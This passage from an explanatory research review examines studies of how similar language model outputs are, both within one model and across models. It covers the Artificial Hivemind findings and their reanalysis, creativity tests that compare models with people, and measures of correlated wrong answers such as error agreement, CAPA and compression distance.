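In the first pair this gives 0 + 0.3, and in the second 0.15 + 0. Answers from two models can therefore become more alike because the centres move closer, or because each model's own answers vary less while the centres stay where they are. Many published comparisons report only the total, so readers can't tell these causes apart.

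### The Artificial Hivemind study

In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues used the name "Artificial Hivemind" both for single models repeating themselves and for different models giving similar answers. They sent 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model and prompt, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of these 2,500 cases.

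They also tried min-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens more strictly when the model is confident and so allows a higher temperature. They report that 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8 at a temperature of 2.

The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising because the same company made both.

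Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt, found the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If each model had its own distinctive answer, they would all have come from one.

### How similar two different ideas are

Random pairs of answers, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, are a weak baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8 because the two answers usually respond to different prompts. A stricter baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

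Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 models from the original study and estimated this baseline in two ways. The first used a program to group nearby embeddings, then counted pairs from different groups. The second had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each prompt and label each answer's main idea. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the figures that Jiang and colleagues reported under min-p sampling.

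| Pairs of answers to one prompt | Prompts | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by embedding group | 50 | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by Claude's labels | 15 | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as reported in the original study | 100 | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same prompt in the same language and format. But pairs in that study exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the rest is a real effect.

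That ratio is rough. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but they present it with a chart of averages per prompt. If it is instead the share of prompts whose average passes 0.8, it isn't comparable with the other two figures. The baseline also comes from text written by models, so any style that all models share raises it, and measuring by how much would require human answers.

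The baseline weakens the claim that different models are alike more than the claim that a single model repeats itself. The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about the same as the baseline score for two different ideas, though the highest, 0.82, is well above it. The human answers in Davey and colleagues' study of 13 languages also suggest a moderate effect between models.

If the 25 models were impossible to tell apart, the 50 most similar answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would be missing from such a draw about 12.5% of the time, so the draw would contain 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models on average. If the models had nothing in common, we would expect all 50 answers to come from one model. The count of eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has measured the same count for 25 people answering 50 times each.

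### One river and a long tail

The best-known chart in the Hivemind paper shows the answers to the time prompt as two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. The researchers made it by reducing each embedding to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this reduction with 15 newer models, the two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clustering programs run on the fuller embeddings found anywhere from 4 to 52 groups, depending on the topic and the program. This wide range is evidence against two tidy clusters, but it doesn't show how many ideas there are.

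Claude Fable 5 labelled what each of the 750 newer answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the 2,150 answers from the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

So the models have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise the rare ones, because a better prompt could bring out alternatives that already appear. But 26 of the 37 images appear only in answers that list several metaphors, and five of the 15 models often answer this way. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images is 1.86. The original description was wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look more repetitive.

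Time is also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind claim, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. People may also prefer to compare time to a river, a metaphor that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from crowd workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

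### Rewording the prompt

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because min-p sampling had not solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't show that all methods other than training will fail. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of human ratings that found no evidence that min-p increases diversity.

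They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out what most language models would say and choose something else. The poet prompt had the largest effect on effective rank, which estimates how many directions the answers vary in:

| Level | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
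| Alpha (within a model) | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Beta (between models) | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Gamma (all answers pooled) | 43.7 | 120.2 |

Beta did not rise when measured by Rao's quadratic entropy. The prompts therefore made each model more varied, but there is little sign that they moved the models' centres apart.

By Claude's labels, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 with the plain prompt to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. However, the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, which makes both results hard to interpret. The researchers did not check whether the reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors. Their experiment shows that a prompt can easily change embedding scores, but not that it can fix repetition.

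### What the original authors changed

The current text of the Hivemind paper differs from the version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. In the earlier caption, the answers "form just two primary clusters"; the current caption refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The current text adds that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The earlier text called for training-level solutions, while the current text describes sampling methods as an important part of the answer and training as another crucial component.

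The revision is incomplete, because the body still mentions "two primary visual clusters" and the abstract still reports a pronounced Hivemind effect. The similarity figures of 79% and 0.71 to 0.82 also remain, which is reasonable because the dispute is about how to interpret them. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers from the same model in their own data.

### Comparing models with people

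Psychologists' creativity tests make it easier to compare models with people, because the answers have a fixed format. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three such tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3:

- The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses for an object, such as a fork.
- Forward Flow starts with a word and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 words.
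- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

They embedded each participant's full set of answers as one text and measured the cosine distance between participants. The effect size in the table is the gap between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
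|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |

The models were about as original as people when scored one at a time. They did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on Forward Flow. But their answers were much more alike than people's were.

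The last row counts only one-word uses, such as "doorstop", because models tended to phrase their uses in similar ways, which could make their lists look alike even if the ideas differed. This cut the gap between people and models from 0.28 to 0.14, so phrasing could account for about half of the gap on this test. The remaining gap is still a large effect.

On the Alternative Uses Task, models from different companies were barely further apart (0.445) than five versions of Llama (0.441). A system prompt that demanded bold answers and promised a $200 reward raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human distance of 0.738.

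The statistical tests treat every pair of models as independent, although each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. This overstates the certainty, so the effect sizes matter more than the tiny p-values. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The published article, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

### Three years of new models

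In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Wenger and three colleagues then examined how the similarity had changed over time. They queried 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026; 68 gave usable answers to the Alternative Uses Task and 67 to the Infinity-Chat prompts. They grouped the models by release date into nine consecutive periods, measured the distance between models from different companies within each period, and fitted a straight line to the distances.

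The distance fell by 0.014 per period on the Alternative Uses Task, from about 0.50 to below 0.40, and by 0.0017 per period on Infinity-Chat, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers refitted the trend line 1,000 times, choosing one model at random from each company in each period, and it always sloped downwards.

The first decline is substantial, about a fifth of the starting distance, while the second is only about 4% on the fitted line. Infinity-Chat is the better guide to what people would notice because it consists of real user questions. The study also drew only one answer per model and prompt, so it can't separate alpha from beta. Models may have moved closer together, or each may have become more repetitive.

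Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, took at least 30 answers per model and prompt, which does allow that separation. They used 25 metrics covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To put the metrics on one scale, they compared the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts and models:

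normalised similarity = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from one model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. The table shows four of the metrics for 18 recent models.

| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
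| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of closing line | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

In the first row, variation within each model accounts for 0.101 of the 0.176 between models, and the distance between the models' centres accounts for the remaining 0.075. Models say similar things in different words, and each has its own habits for ending an answer.

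The bottom score exaggerates the difference, though. A closing line depends little on the prompt, so a random pair differs about as much as a pair from different models, and the formula necessarily gives a score close to 0. Qiu and colleagues warn that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such metrics.

The comparison over time covers 15 open-weight models, one per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five families. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 metrics that changed significantly. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, in line with the earlier trend study, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%.

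The two measures of meaning, whole-answer embeddings and sentence matching, therefore give opposite results, and human ratings agree more closely with sentence matching. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.606 with sentence matching and 0.417 with whole-answer embeddings. The annotators gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 only 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

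This is good evidence that newer models repeat themselves more. The evidence that they are becoming less like one another is weaker, because it comes from five families whose models also changed in size and design. Much of the increase in distance between models is in superficial features. The distance rose by 169% for closing lines and by 78% for vocabulary-richness scores.

A trend across releases can also reflect which models companies choose to release. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 models on how uncommon their one-word answers were. Within six companies' product lines, newer models gave more common answers, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Comparing small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships reduced the correlation to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

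### Agreeing on wrong answers

If models make the same mistakes, asking several of them for a second opinion gives false reassurance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Agreement on right answers isn't evidence of likeness, since any two accurate models will share most of them. So the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong:

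error agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions that both models got wrong

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

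Random picking understates how often unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of all wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third. Two unrelated models that both err would then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. An average agreement of 60% may therefore be much closer to independence than the random baseline suggests.

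Faulty answer keys have the same effect, since models that give the true answer are all marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in rough numerical estimation. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so bad keys were not the main cause. The study also found that shared errors limit the benefit of averaging models. Averaging 15 models would shrink the error by a factor of 3.87 if their errors were independent, but on two data sets the factor was only 1.00 and 1.04.

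Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring, with up to 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, all 20 would reject 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, all 20 rejected about 20%. Using different models therefore didn't give applicants 20 independent chances. Some agreement between models is desirable, though, because good judges should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

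### Adjusting agreement for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions instead of only the shared errors, and then subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, their measure, CAPA, is

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

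CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347 = 0.42. Two models with 95% accuracy that agree on 95% of questions score only slightly higher, at 0.48, although their raw agreement is 15 points higher.

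CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its final choice. Observed agreement is then the chance that answers sampled from the two models match. This distinguishes a model that is certain of a wrong answer from one that narrowly prefers it. However, like the simple baseline for error agreement, the formula treats all wrong options as equally likely.

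### Why agreement rises with accuracy

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy have a predicted error agreement of 60%. The prediction rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation above average and falls to 52% if both are one below. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. The pattern holds after controlling for the developer and, on the Hugging Face data, for the models' architecture and size.

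One explanation is that developers are converging on similar training data and methods. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, strengthens the trend.

A simpler explanation is that accurate models get a different set of questions wrong than weak models do. For example, weak models might fail every question on a 100-question test. On 80 of the questions, each weak model guesses among three wrong options, and on the other 20, every model, weak or strong, picks the same wrong option. Two weak models then give the same wrong answer on about 27 of the 80 questions and on all of the other 20, so their error agreement is 47%. Two strong models answer the 80 correctly and miss only the 20, so their error agreement is 100%, even though they are no more alike on those 20 questions than the weak models are.

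Kim and colleagues' regression doesn't control for this, so their result doesn't show that better models think more alike. The result still matters in practice, because a user who asks one strong model to check another's answer is relying on it for the questions where the two are most likely to share an error.

### Predicting shared failures from unrelated answers

Measuring shared errors directly requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict them from open-ended answers, using file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, the distance between two models' answers is

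compression distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here xy is the two answers joined together. Suppose the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they share nothing, the joined text compresses to 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If they share some phrasing and the joined text compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is 0.6.

This distance also depends on the length of the answers and which characters they use. To remove these influences, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of every answer 20 times and measured the distance between the shuffled versions. They used a regression to predict each real distance from the shuffled one, and kept the difference between the real and predicted values. This difference depends on the order of the text, and is higher when two models arrange their answers more differently.

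They computed it for all 703 pairs of 38 models, using 100 Infinity-Chat prompts. They then scored the same pairs on ten benchmarks, including mathematics, science and reasoning tests:

shared failure = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

If at least one of two models is wrong in 100 cases, both are wrong in 50 of them, and they give the same wrong answer in 30, the score is 0.30. The researchers then corrected for chance by using the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Unlike the simpler baselines, this estimate accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

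With the models' accuracy and the embedding distance between their answers held fixed, the partial rank correlation between the compression score and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, so pairs that write more differently tend to share fewer wrong answers. Embedding distance, with accuracy held fixed, had a correlation of only −0.019 with shared failure, so how similar two models' answers are in meaning barely helps predict whether they will fail together.

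The link is weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. With two stronger embedding models as the control, the correlation weakens to −0.128 and −0.106. It also weakens when gzip or bzip2 is used for compression. Tieman and Markou call the score a measure of how differently models generate their answers, but it is computed only from the text, and two models could produce similar text in different ways.

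Small differences between models can still be useful when choosing which ones to combine. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse groups of five models, according to the Vendi Score computed from their measure, and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Each group answered by majority vote and gave no answer if fewer than three models agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 72.4 correct answers and 11.4 wrong ones, compared with 71.6 and 12.7 for the other groups. When the rule required four matching votes, the diverse groups mainly declined to answer more often.
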